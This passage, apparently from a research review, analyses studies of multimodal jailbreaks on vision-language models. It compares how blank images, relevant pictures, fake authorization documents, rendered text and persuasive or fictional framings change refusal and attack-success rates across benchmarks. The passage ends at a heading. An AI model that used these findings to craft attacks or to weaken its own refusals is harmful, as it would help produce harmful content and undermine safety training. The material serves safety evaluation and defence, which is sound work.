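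This method comes from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models at three layers each. In all 15 combinations of model and layer, harmless images and attack images changed the hidden state in similar directions. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two directions were almost identical, but the attack images moved the state further. Subtracting the average change for harmless images at that layer raised the refusal rate for attack prompts from 16% to 62%, while a random change left it at 16%.

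Those figures come from a search for refusal phrases at the start of the response. When Yin and colleagues used a language model as the judge, the average gain across the 15 combinations fell from about 41 points to 8, mainly because the judge already counted most of the original responses as refusals. Subtracting the change still had a larger effect than a random change in 13 combinations. Their results support the idea that images have a shared effect on refusal, but the size of that effect depends heavily on what counts as a refusal.

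### A blank image as the baseline for pictures

The images in the blank-image study were unrelated to the requests, so the results show what the presence of an image can do, but not how much a relevant picture would add. Zhang and colleagues also measured refusals, not harm, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on what an attacker gains. They tested no closed models, whose providers may also filter inputs and outputs.

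Even so, the shifts are large enough to distort any comparison between a picture and plain text. If a relevant picture lowered the Clean LLaVA checkpoint's refusals of harmful requests to 25%, the rate would be 37 points lower than with plain text, but a blank canvas alone lowers it by about 33 points. If a picture left Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals at 90%, the same as with plain text, it would seem to have no effect, but the rate would be 7 points lower than with a blank canvas.

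Older results show the same problem. In HADES, the blank canvas produced most of the rise in attack success on four of the six models. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless pictures. The share of unsafe responses was 1.9% with text alone, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original pictures, so the blank image accounted for 55 points of the 60-point rise. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the share was higher with the blank image (38.5%) than with the original pictures (31.8%).

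The baseline also has to come from the same model, because opposite shifts can cancel in an average across models. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding a blank image raised the average attack success rate by only 2.2 points, but the rates for individual models may have changed more.

A blank canvas isn't always a good substitute for a photograph. On MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the canvas lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 93.9% to 69.6%, but the single unrelated photograph lowered it only to 87.5%. A relevant photograph that brought the rate to 75% would appear to strengthen refusal compared with the canvas but weaken it compared with the unrelated photograph.

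## Which features of the picture matter

To find out which features of a picture weaken refusal, an experimenter has to change the picture while keeping the request the same. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale in MMJailBench (August 2026). They also varied the wording of the request and the form of the instruction, so the picture's effect can be compared with the effects of those changes.

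### The design of MMJailBench

Wang and colleagues drew up 272 harmful intents in nine domains, such as cyber abuse, economic harm and violence. They combined every intent with six wordings, five pictures and two forms of instruction:

$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320$$

Sixteen models each received all 16,320 inputs, giving 261,120 responses in total. Eight ran from public weights, and the other eight were accessed through their providers' interfaces. GPT-5 judged the responses. On a checked sample, the success rate based on its judgments was within 0.3 percentage points of the rate based on human experts' judgments.

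Each of the six wordings puts the intent in a frame, such as an academic analysis or a fictional story, instead of making a plain request. Each intent has five pictures, which show a dangerous context, a work scene related to the task, a person in a professional role, an identity credential, and a document that authorises the activity. A vision-language model wrote a description of each picture, and image generators drew it. The instruction is either typed next to the picture or rendered as text and joined to it.

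The models differed enormously. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the inputs and GLM-4.6V to 78.4%.

### Relevant pictures against blank and unrelated ones

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the five pictures with control images or with no image. The first two columns of numbers below are their results, and the last two are averages calculated from the rates they list for each model. All numbers are attack success rates in per cent.

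| Image | Rate in the comparison | Change from no image | Average of all 16 models | Average of the 12 models outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization document | 47.73 | +12.96 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Identity credential | 45.24 | +10.47 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Task scenario | 44.87 | +10.10 | 46.1 | 46.6 |
| Professional role | 43.60 | +8.83 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.22 | +8.45 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
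| Blank image | 36.96 | +2.19 | | |
| Noise | 35.53 | +0.76 | | |
| Nature image | 35.49 | +0.72 | | |
| No image | 34.77 | 0 | | |

The comparison covers only four of the 16 models: Step3-VL-10B, Gemma-3-12B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The appendix discusses these four, and their average rates match all five picture results to two decimal places. The other 12 models have no published rate without a picture, so the increase of up to 13 points may not apply to them.

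The comparison also seems to pool typed instructions with instructions rendered as images, because each rate for one model comes from 3,264 responses (272 intents × 6 wordings × 2 forms). About half of the "no image" inputs therefore probably still contained an image of text. If so, the increase of 12.96 points averages the effect of adding a picture to typed text with the effect of adding one to rendered text.

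Even with these limits, the comparison is good evidence that relevance matters. The rates for all five relevant pictures were 7.7 to 12.2 points higher than the rate for the unrelated nature image. In a controlled experiment on HADES data, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) also found higher attack success when the image and the text were closer in meaning.

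The effect varied across the four models. Wang and colleagues describe large gaps between relevant and control images on Step3-VL and Doubao and a smaller one on Gemma. Claude's rate was relatively high with no image. If the authorization document did not raise Claude's rate, it must have raised the other three models' rates by about 17 points on average.

### Danger and apparent authority

Pictures of danger had the smallest effect of the five, so a picture doesn't need to look dangerous to weaken refusal. This is compatible with the rising trend in HADES, where the requests were masked and more harmful pictures could also have made them clearer. In MMJailBench the instruction already states the intent, so a picture of danger does little to clarify it.

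Signs of permission had the largest effect in the four models compared, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they make a request look legitimate. However, results from the other 12 models support this finding less strongly. Of the five pictures, the authorization document had the highest rate in all four compared models but in only four of the other 12, and the dangerous context had the highest rate in another four. The authorization document led the dangerous context by 4.5 points in the compared models and by 0.4 points in the others.

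The result for professional roles also complicates the explanation. A picture of a qualified person suggests legitimacy too, but it had the lowest average rate across the 16 models and the lowest rate in eight of them. If apparent authority in general weakened refusal, this picture should have had a higher rate.

One possible reason is that documents and credentials contain writing. Wang and colleagues made these two pictures with a different image generator because it could produce coherent text, so the two differ from the other three in generator and legibility as well as in authority. A readable document might also restate the task. Testing an official-looking document that grants no permission, or a permit for an unrelated activity, would help to separate these features.

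Other experiments do support an effect of authority. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o complied less often when they removed marks of authority from otherwise similar inputs. The effect isn't limited to harmful requests, since *GradeTrap* (2026) found that authority cues in images also shift models' judgements when the models have instructions to ignore them. There is therefore fairly good evidence that authority can matter, but weaker evidence that it matters more than other relevant content in most models.

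To look for a trace of the effect inside Gemma-3-12B, Wang and colleagues compared the hidden state just before the response for matched inputs with an authorization document and with a picture of danger. The two states diverged in the later layers, most sharply at layer 42. They estimated the direction of this difference on one set of inputs and found the same displacement on others, in every harm domain. When the image was a document, the model also gave less attention at layer 42 to the image and to the words naming the harmful task.

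These measurements show that Gemma represents the two kinds of picture differently, which one would expect whether or not the difference affects refusal. Wang and colleagues also chose inputs in which authorization documents featured prominently. They did not add or remove the difference in representation to see whether the response changed, as Zhang and colleagues did with a blank image, so the link to refusal is only a correlation.

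### The much larger effect of wording

Changing the wording had a far greater effect than changing the picture. The table gives attack success rates and the differences between them. The averages for wording and pictures are again calculated from each model's rates.

| What changes | Options | Lowest and highest average over 16 models | Smallest and largest range within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
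| Wording | 6 | 23.0% to 64.4% | 8.8 to 90.8 points |
| Picture | 5 | 44.0% to 46.7% | 0.8 to 11.3 points |
| Typed or rendered instruction | 2 | 40.6% to 50.7% | 0.8 to 50.5 points |

In every model, the rate varied more with the wording than with the picture. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 0.7% to 91.4% across wordings, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% across pictures. The ratio between the two ranges was smallest on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the rate varied by 15.6 points across wordings and 6.5 points across pictures.

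The range for pictures measures only how much the choice among five relevant pictures matters. It leaves out the effect of adding a relevant picture where there was none, which was 8 to 13 points in the four models that have a baseline. Wang and colleagues also describe the picture effects as "consistently positive across models", but a range can't show this, because the highest rate minus the lowest is never negative.

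This comparison also favors wording, because researchers already knew that several of the frames could get around refusal. Five ordinary paraphrases would probably have produced a smaller range. The comparison shows that a strong change of wording has more effect than changing from one relevant picture to another, but it doesn't show that text always matters more than images.

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar result with a different method. They tested 20 models with harmful goals placed inside a short comic. On most models, the comics succeeded far more often than plain requests or the same goals written over unrelated images. But text-only versions of the stories produced much of the same increase, and on some models they matched or exceeded the comics. Without the text-only versions,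 the drawings would have seemed to cause an effect that came largely from the story.

### Typed and rendered instructions

Typed instructions in MMJailBench had an attack success rate of 50.70%, compared with 40.59% for the same instructions rendered as text in an image. Both conditions included a picture, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding one. Misreading explains little of the average gap. Models misunderstood 4.14% of the rendered instructions and 0.37% of the typed ones. Excluding those responses, the success rates were 42.34% for rendered instructions and 50.89% for typed ones.

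Models complied more with typed instructions in all 18 subcategories of harm, by 6 to 12 points. The gap varied much more across models, reaching 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi-K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues do not say which format each of these gaps favours, but all three must favour typed text, because the other models' gaps are too small to produce the overall average otherwise. These three models account for almost three quarters of that average. Across the remaining 13, compliance was only about 3 points higher for typed text on average, and at least some of those models must have complied more with rendered text.

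With an average misreading rate of 4% across 16 models, a single model could still misread nearly two thirds of its rendered instructions. LLaVA-OneVision's large gap could therefore reflect poor reading, firmer refusal or both, and that model's own misreading rate would settle which.

### Why the blank image had so little effect on average

The blank image raised attack success by only 2.2 points in MMJailBench, although Zhang and colleagues found large effects in single models. Averaging is enough to explain the difference. Across Zhang and colleagues' 22 settings, the blank image changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 9.2 points, ignoring direction. Because the rises and falls mostly cancel, the net change was an average fall of 2.7 points.

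With only four models, the average also depends heavily on which four they are. The changes that Zhang and colleagues measured have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the average of four settings picked at random would typically miss the overall average by

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points.}$$

We can therefore infer little about any one model from an average close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested only one of the four models in the comparison, Gemma-3-12B, and its refusal rate on harmful requests was 15.6 percentage points higher with a blank image. Wang and colleagues plotted each model's rate under each control but did not give the numbers.

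The pooled design probably reduced the effect further. If half of the inputs already contained an image of the instruction, adding a blank image to them could not show the effect of going from no image to one.

Different wording is a less certain explanation. Zhang and colleagues used plain requests, while the frames in MMJailBench push some success rates close to 0% or 100%, leaving little room for an image to change them. On Gemma, though, success rates across the six wordings range from 19% to 98%. Applying the threshold shift that Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma (0.69 towards refusal) to each of those rates would lower their average by about 17 points. Extreme rates would therefore not hide the effect, at least if attack success follows the same curve as refusal. The frames could still change how the model responds to an image, but testing this would require plain and framed requests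 on the same models.

The two groups also measured different outcomes. A model can refuse less often without producing more responses that count as successes under Wang and colleagues' strict cutoff, which could make the effect smaller in some models. This difference can't be a general explanation, because a blank image raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5 by 28 points in HADES.

### Picture content when the text already weakens refusal

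The frames in MMJailBench weaken refusal to varying degrees. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested image content in a more extreme case, using text attacks chosen for their success against language models. It paired 5,000 of these prompts with each of four types of image: a picture generated from the prompt's keywords, a blank image, random noise, and an unrelated photograph. The table gives average attack success rates over ten open models, calculated from the published results. The last column covers a small group of prompts that reword the request persuasively.

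| Image | All prompts | Persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant generated picture | 57.6% | 36.6% |
| Blank image | 57.3% | 36.3% |
| Random noise | 56.8% | 34.4% |
| Unrelated photograph | 54.3% | 29.2% |

The relevant picture did better than the unrelated photograph in all ten models, by 1.5 to 6.2 points. But the blank image did just as well as the relevant picture, with a higher rate in five models and a lower one in the other five. The difference therefore probably arose because the photograph distracted the models from the request, rather than because the relevant picture's content helped.

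The gap between the relevant picture and the photograph was wider for the persuasive rewordings, at 7.4 points. These prompts succeeded less often, so the image could make more of a difference. On average, the relevant picture still had no real advantage over a blank one, but results varied by model. The relevant picture was 5 points ahead on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 8.5 points behind on the smaller InstructBLIP model.

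Luo and colleagues conclude that strong text attacks work regardless of the image. Their results support this for the choice among the four images they tested, but they did not run the prompts on the same vision-language models without an image. On the underlying language models, the prompts had an average success rate of 68.7%. This is not a suitable baseline, because training on images also changed the models and the researchers had selected the prompts partly for their success on some of the same language models.

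Relevant pictures beat a blank image by 6 to 11 points in MMJailBench but by almost nothing in JailBreakV. One plausible reason is that JailBreakV uses stronger text. It also tested older models, which were probably worse at interpreting a scene, and its pictures, made from the keywords of long attack prompts, may not show the harmful request very clearly.

The picture can still matter when the text is strong. *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (2025) reports that an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which depends on the model interpreting several images, succeeded 82.8% of the time with relevant pictures, 75.5% with coloured boxes and 69.9% with noise.

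### Realism, source, objects and actions

*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest test of whether a picture's realism matters. The researchers collected 75 images from the web and paired each with a question about the scene that did not state the harmful goal. They then redrew every image in four styles and kept the questions the same. Averaged over eight models, the attack success rate was 61.5% with the originals, 61.7% with film noir versions, 59.7% with pencil sketches, 57.0% with pixel art, and 57.0% with oil paintings.

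Realism therefore made little difference to the average, even though the models had to infer the goal from the picture. GPT-5.6 Luna may be an exception. It gave harmful answers for 48 of the 75 original images and for 38 to 40 in each of the other styles, but with so few scenes, some of this difference could be chance. The judge counted a response as a success with a harmfulness score as low as 3 out of 10 if it was sufficiently detailed and relevant, so the overall success rate is not comparable with that of MMJailBench.

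Wu and colleagues also grouped the scenes by stage of activity. The success rate was 64.4% for scenes before an activity, 57.8% for an activity in progress and 55.9% for its outcome. Each stage used a different set of 25 tasks, so these differences may come from the tasks. A fair test would show the same activity at all three stages.

The effect of a picture's source is harder to isolate. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared real internet memes with images from MM-SafetyBench, using 514 harmful requests and five open models.

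| Image | Refusal rate | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| Rendered text | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Generated picture | 33.2% | 51.2% |
| Generated picture with rendered text | 31.3% | 54.2% |
| Meme | 26.3% | 59.0% |

The memes produced the highest average rate of harmful responses, but this does not show that real images are more dangerous than generated ones. Lee and colleagues had a language model write each request to suit a particular meme, but drew the other images at random from the matching category of MM-SafetyBench. The memes were therefore more relevant to the requests, and memes often contain writing as well. They also did not lead on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, memes and generated pictures with rendered text tied at 60.1%.

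Harmful responses in this test did not always carry out the request. On the full set of memes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate of harmful responses rose from 30.0% without the image to 70.5% with it, but its rate of completed tasks rose only from 11.7% to 17.2%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from harmful responses that gave users little of what they asked for. The comparison also had no blank-image control.

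None of these studies pairs a web photograph with a generated picture of the same scene. Redrawing a photograph comes close, but the new version keeps the original's objects and composition, which an image generator working from a written description might get wrong. The studies also don't separate the effect of objects from that of actions. An experimenter could do so with three pictures of the same tool, lying on a table, in harmless use and in harmful use, each attached to the same explicit request. If all three weakened refusal equally, recognising the object would be enough to cause the effect.

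## How models of 2025 and 2026 treat pictures and rendered text

In the MM-SafetyBench tests of 2023, open models gave far more harmful answers to rendered text than to pictures. Li and colleagues compared the two on ten newer open models in their August 2026 study of safety neurons. When only the image conveyed the harm, every model instead refused rendered text more often than pictures. When the written query stated the whole request, most models refused it whatever the image showed.

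### The requests and images in VISAFE-EVAL

Li and colleagues call their benchmark VISAFE-EVAL. They started with 1,873 harmful intents from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench and filtered them for quality, which left 992. They then kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Each intent appears with eight image conditions and three kinds of text, so each model receives

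$$472 \times 8 \times 3 = 11{,}328 \text{ inputs.}$$

The image conditions are no image, a blank canvas, random noise, an unrelated harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the full request shown as printed text, handwriting or a poster. MM-SafetyBench supplied the harmful pictures for 370 intents, and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell made those for the other 102.

GPT-4o labelled every response as either a refusal or compliance. It counted a response as a refusal if the tested model declined, gave only warnings, or avoided the request with a generic reply. There was no separate label for responses in which the model misread the image.

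### Explicit requests

The table gives refusal rates in per cent for explicit harmful requests. "Rendered text" is the printed version.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless photograph | Harmful picture | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
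| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| **Mean** | 92.6 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

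Adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by 5 points or less in seven of the ten models. The rate fell most in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused about 65 fewer of the 472 requests. In about half the cases where the picture turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. GLM-4.1V's refusal rate also fell, by 11 points, although Li and colleagues do not list it among the exceptions. Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose by 10 points, but a blank canvas produced the same rise, so the picture's content doesn't explain it.

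Nine of the ten models refused less often with the harmful picture than with the harmless photograph, and the tenth refused equally often. On average, the share of requests that the models did not refuse rose from 5.0% with the photograph to 9.1% with the harmful picture. Comparing the harmful picture only with no image hides this small but consistent difference.

Some of this difference may come from the harmless photographs. They produced more refusals than the blank canvas in all ten models, perhaps because some replies discussed the unrelated scene and the judge counted them as avoiding the request. Compared with the blank canvas, the harmful picture lowered the average refusal rate by only 1.6 points.

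The choice of intents also affects what these results can show. The models already refused almost all of the requests as plain text, so an image had little room to raise the refusal rate. An image that changed decisions at random would appear to weaken refusal, because there were many more refusals than answers to overturn.

Li and colleagues asked models harmless questions, taken from a set that models almost always answer, with and without images. On average, the models refused 2.6% of these questions with no image, 13.9% with a harmless photograph, 18.0% with a harmful picture and 29.2% with an image of a harmful request rendered as text. Most of the increase seen with the harmful picture therefore also occurred with a harmless photograph, but the rendered request clearly raised refusals further in most models.

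### The neutral query

The neutral query asks for the steps of whatever activity the image shows, so only the image can show that the request is harmful. The table again gives refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Harmful picture | Rendered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 78.8 | +16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3 | 72.3 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 95.1 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.7 | 97.6 | +8.9 |
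| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4 | 100.0 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8 | 93.9 | +43.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8 | 89.2 | +31.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4 | 87.1 | +31.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1 | 99.5 | +10.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 10.4 | 61.7 | +51.3 |
| **Mean** | 65.3 | 87.5 | +22.2 |

On average, the models refused requests rendered as text in an image only 5 percentage points less often than the same requests typed without an image. So in most of these models, the refusal that developers trained with text extends to words inside an image.

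Li and colleagues argue that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image, not on the harm the image depicts. The gap between the columns supports the first half of this claim. The second half is harder to reconcile with the results for four models, which refused about 89% or more of the pictures even though neither the query nor the scene stated the request in words. Those models seem to recognise harm in a picture. They might also often refuse the neutral query when the photograph is harmless, but this can't be checked because the published results for that query include no harmless images.

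The two models that reason before answering had the lowest refusal rates for pictures and the widest gaps. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the pictures and its thinking variant 50.8%, although both refused about 98% of explicit requests with the same pictures attached. Reasoning may lead the model to interpret the scene as harmless. A sample of its answers would show whether this happened or whether the model recognised the harm and complied anyway.

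### How far the 2023 ranking has reversed

In these results, models resist harmful requests in rendered text more than those in pictures. This appears to reverse the MM-SafetyBench ranking, but the two experiments differ in ways other than the age of the models.

| | MM-SafetyBench | VISAFE-EVAL, neutral query |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The request without its key phrase | The same neutral query every time |
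| Rendered text | The key phrase | The whole request |
| Picture | Generated from the key phrase | Mostly pictures from MM-SafetyBench |
| Main outcome | Harmful answers | Refusals |

LLaVA-1.5 gave few harmful answers to pictures in 2023, apparently mainly because it misunderstood them rather than because it refused. A newer model could likewise refuse pictures less often than rendered requests and still give fewer harmful answers to the pictures. The 2026 refusal rates rank in the opposite order from what the old attack rates would suggest, but they do not show that pictures now elicit more harmful content.

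The rendered text also differs. VISAFE-EVAL renders the plain request, and the FigStep experiments showed in 2023 that rendering a plain question as an image was not an effective attack. The change in ranking may therefore be partly due to the change in format.

The picture and the rendered text also carry different information. In the harmless example from earlier, the rendered request would be "Explain how to fold a paper crane", while the picture would show only the crane. A model asked for the steps of the activity shown might explain how to fold a crane, paint one or hang one from a ceiling. Even when the intent is harmful, some plausible interpretations of the picture would be harmless. GPT-4o judged the text of the query and the response without the image, and it would probably label a helpful answer to a harmless interpretation as compliance.

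The ratio used earlier to compare pictures with words in MM-SafetyBench, applied here to refusals, shows how much of the gap this could explain. If a model recognises every rendered request, and refuses equally often whenever it recognises the harmful intent but never otherwise, the share of pictures it recognises is

$$\text{InternVL3.5-8B: } \frac{57.8}{89.2} \approx 65\% \qquad\qquad \text{GLM-4.1V: } \frac{10.4}{61.7} \approx 17\%$$

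A figure of 65% is plausible for pictures generated from short phrases. The 17% for GLM-4.1V is hard to believe, because the same calculation gives 93% for Qwen3.5-9B, a model of the same size that saw the same pictures. GLM-4.1V also refused only 5.7% of a separate set of images that two OpenAI models had rated as clearly harmful and as showing an activity with steps. So it does seem to refuse pictures rarely, though its answers may have been less harmful than the low rate suggests.

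A better test would give the newer models the original masked requests, with the key phrase either rendered as text or shown as a picture. A judge that sees the image could then label each response as harmful, a refusal or neither.

### The dispute over whether text or image decides

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, because a blank image shifted the refusal threshold in most of their model settings. However, they quote the sentence without its opening, which limits the claim to intents that most models refuse as text. Li and colleagues do make much the same claim without that limit in their closing section.

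The two groups mostly tested different kinds of requests. In VISAFE-EVAL, models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless questions, so even a large shift in the threshold for refusing changes few decisions. Zhang and colleagues included harmless requests that sound risky, many of which lie near the threshold. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests rose by about 1.5 points in both studies, but its refusals of Zhang and colleagues' risky-sounding harmless requests rose by 27 points.

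VISAFE-EVAL shows the same shift when its rates are converted to the threshold measure. The table gives the converted results for the five models that both groups tested, using the harmful requests and the harmless questions. A positive shift means more refusal. The blank-image study ran the last two models with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Harmful refused: none → blank | Harmless refused: none → blank | Shift in VISAFE-EVAL | Shift in the blank-image study |
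|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 6.1 → 15.3 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 2.0 → 5.3 | +0.36 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 1.1 → 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 2.4 → 3.1 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 3.0 → 3.3 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

The VISAFE-EVAL shifts are uncertain by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, because rates so close to 0% and 100% depend on a few requests. Even so, the two large shifts appear in both datasets. The groups disagree more about how to describe the models' behavior than about the behavior itself.

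The blank-image data support Li and colleagues' use of "primarily", which is a claim about relative size. In all 22 settings, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless plain-text requests was larger than the change a blank image made to either rate. The closest case was the Clean version of LLaVA-1.5, where the gap was 41 points and the image's largest effect was 32.5 points. The harmless requests also sounded risky, so ordinary questions would probably make the effect of the text look even larger.

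The VISAFE-EVAL results support only the narrower conclusion that, in most of these models, an image rarely overturns the refusal of a request that the text makes plainly harmful, so "not the image" is too strong. A blank image reversed the decision on about a third of some models' requests, and in the neutral-query test the image alone changed GLM-4.1V's refusal rate by 51 points. The blank-image results show that the conclusion doesn't extend to requests near the threshold for refusal. How a relevant picture affects those requests is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues used only blank images and unrelated photographs.

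### Closed models

Both studies used open models. Results for closed assistants often combine different kinds of image or report a measure other than refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change in safety training from outright refusals to "safe completions", which are meant to give as much help as the safety policy allows. So the company's main metric in its tests of disallowed content is the share of responses that are not unsafe. A model can score well on this metric while refusing very little, so the scores can't be compared with the refusal rates in VISAFE-EVAL.

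Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party listing, lists image-input scores from 93.5 to 100 for GPT-4o, o3 and two GPT-5 models across six kinds of harm, including hate, self-harm and attack planning. It does not give separate scores for photographs, generated pictures and rendered text.

In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested open and closed models with eight attacks that need no access to a model's internals, and they report results by attack method. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for FigStep, which uses only rendered text, and for the image method from MM-SafetyBench.

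| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.20 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4o | 9.67 | 11.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.20 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.80 | 24.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (open) | 30.93 | 10.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B (open) | 28.33 | 27.75 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (open) | 44.53 | 28.95 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B, open) | 51.27 | 49.97 |
| Kimi-VL (open) | 39.93 | 35.36 |

The second column may reflect the effect of written text as well as pictures. Jia and colleagues generated a photo for each key phrase, but they do not say whether they added the caption that MM-SafetyBench normally places below it. They also ran HADES, which succeeded 24.53% of the time on Gemini and 1.80% on Claude, but it includes a written phrase by design.

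Among these four closed models, only Gemini showed a large difference between the methods, and it was more vulnerable to the picture-based attack. The gaps for GPT-5 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. All five open models gave harmful answers more often to FigStep, though the difference was tiny for Gemma and GLM-4.1V. Qwen3-VL-30B answered FigStep three times as often as the picture-based attack, whereas the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-32B refused rendered requests more often than pictures in VISAFE-EVAL. FigStep's rewording probably explains part of that contrast, so newer models that resist plain rendered requests don't necessarily resist rendered text in general.

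GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same success rate on FigStep, but the judge gave GPT-5's responses an average of 3.70 out of 5 for detail and Claude's 1.50. GPT-5 may often have given a detailed safe answer where Claude declined briefly, which would fit OpenAI's description of how it trained GPT-5.

MMJailBench gives rates for specific kinds of picture on four closed models. As before, the figures are attack success rates in per cent.

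| Model | Authorization document | Identity credential | Task scene | Professional role | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.02 | 8.33 | 9.90 | 8.15 | 8.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.75 | 28.16 | 34.59 | 31.16 | 29.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44.00 | 45.16 | 43.72 | 42.34 | 44.64 |

The kind of picture made little difference on GPT-5, Claude or Grok. It mattered more on Gemini, where the authorization document had the lowest rate of the five kinds. This contradicts the idea that official documents are especially effective.

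Wang and colleagues likewise averaged each rate over six wordings and over typed and rendered instructions, so half of the inputs also had the instruction written in an image. One wording, which asks the model to complete a structured outline, produced about 60% of Claude's harmful answers and 70% of GPT-5's. Of these four models, only Claude was in the comparison without pictures, so the rates for the other three can't show whether a picture made those models more or less likely to comply.

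## Why refusal weakens when a picture is involved

Researchers have offered five main explanations for why a model refuses a request in plain text but answers it when a picture is involved. Two concern training. Developers may have left safety examples out of the image training data, or training on images may have damaged refusals that the language model had already learned. The other three concern how the model processes a request. An image may make harmful input look safer to the model, the model may refuse mainly in response to words, or it may recognise the harm and follow the instruction anyway.

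### Image training without safety examples

In the MM-SafetyBench paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that a picture related to the request activates the model's "vision-language alignment module", which connects the image encoder to the language model. "Alignment" here means matching images with text, not safety. Developers usually train this module on data without safety examples, so a model that relies on it may fail to recognise a harmful request. With an unrelated image, the language model would dominate and refuse. Liu and colleagues proposed this to explain their pilot results and did not test it inside the model.

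The idea fits the pilot, where relevant photographs raised attack success far more than unrelated ones, and MMJailBench, where relevant pictures had a smaller advantage. It does not fit HADES, where a blank image with no relevance to the request raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 28 points. LLaVA's design is also a problem for the idea, because every image passes through the same projection layer, so relevance can't switch that layer on or off. Relevance can only matter later, in the language model, where visual tokens and words interact.

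A broader version of the idea avoids this problem. If nearly every training example with an image ended in a helpful answer, the model may have learned to be helpful whenever an image is present. Adding refusals to the image data should then reverse the effect. In their study of safety alignment degradation, Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of harmful requests accompanied by harmless pictures, compared with 2.0% for a version whose training data included the VLGuard safety examples.

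That result doesn't prove that missing examples caused the problem, because enough refusal training would lower the rate whatever the cause. The blank-image study provides better evidence, because the same blank canvas made LLaVA-1.5 refuse less often when the model had been trained without those examples and more often when it had been trained with them.

### Erosion of refusal during fine-tuning

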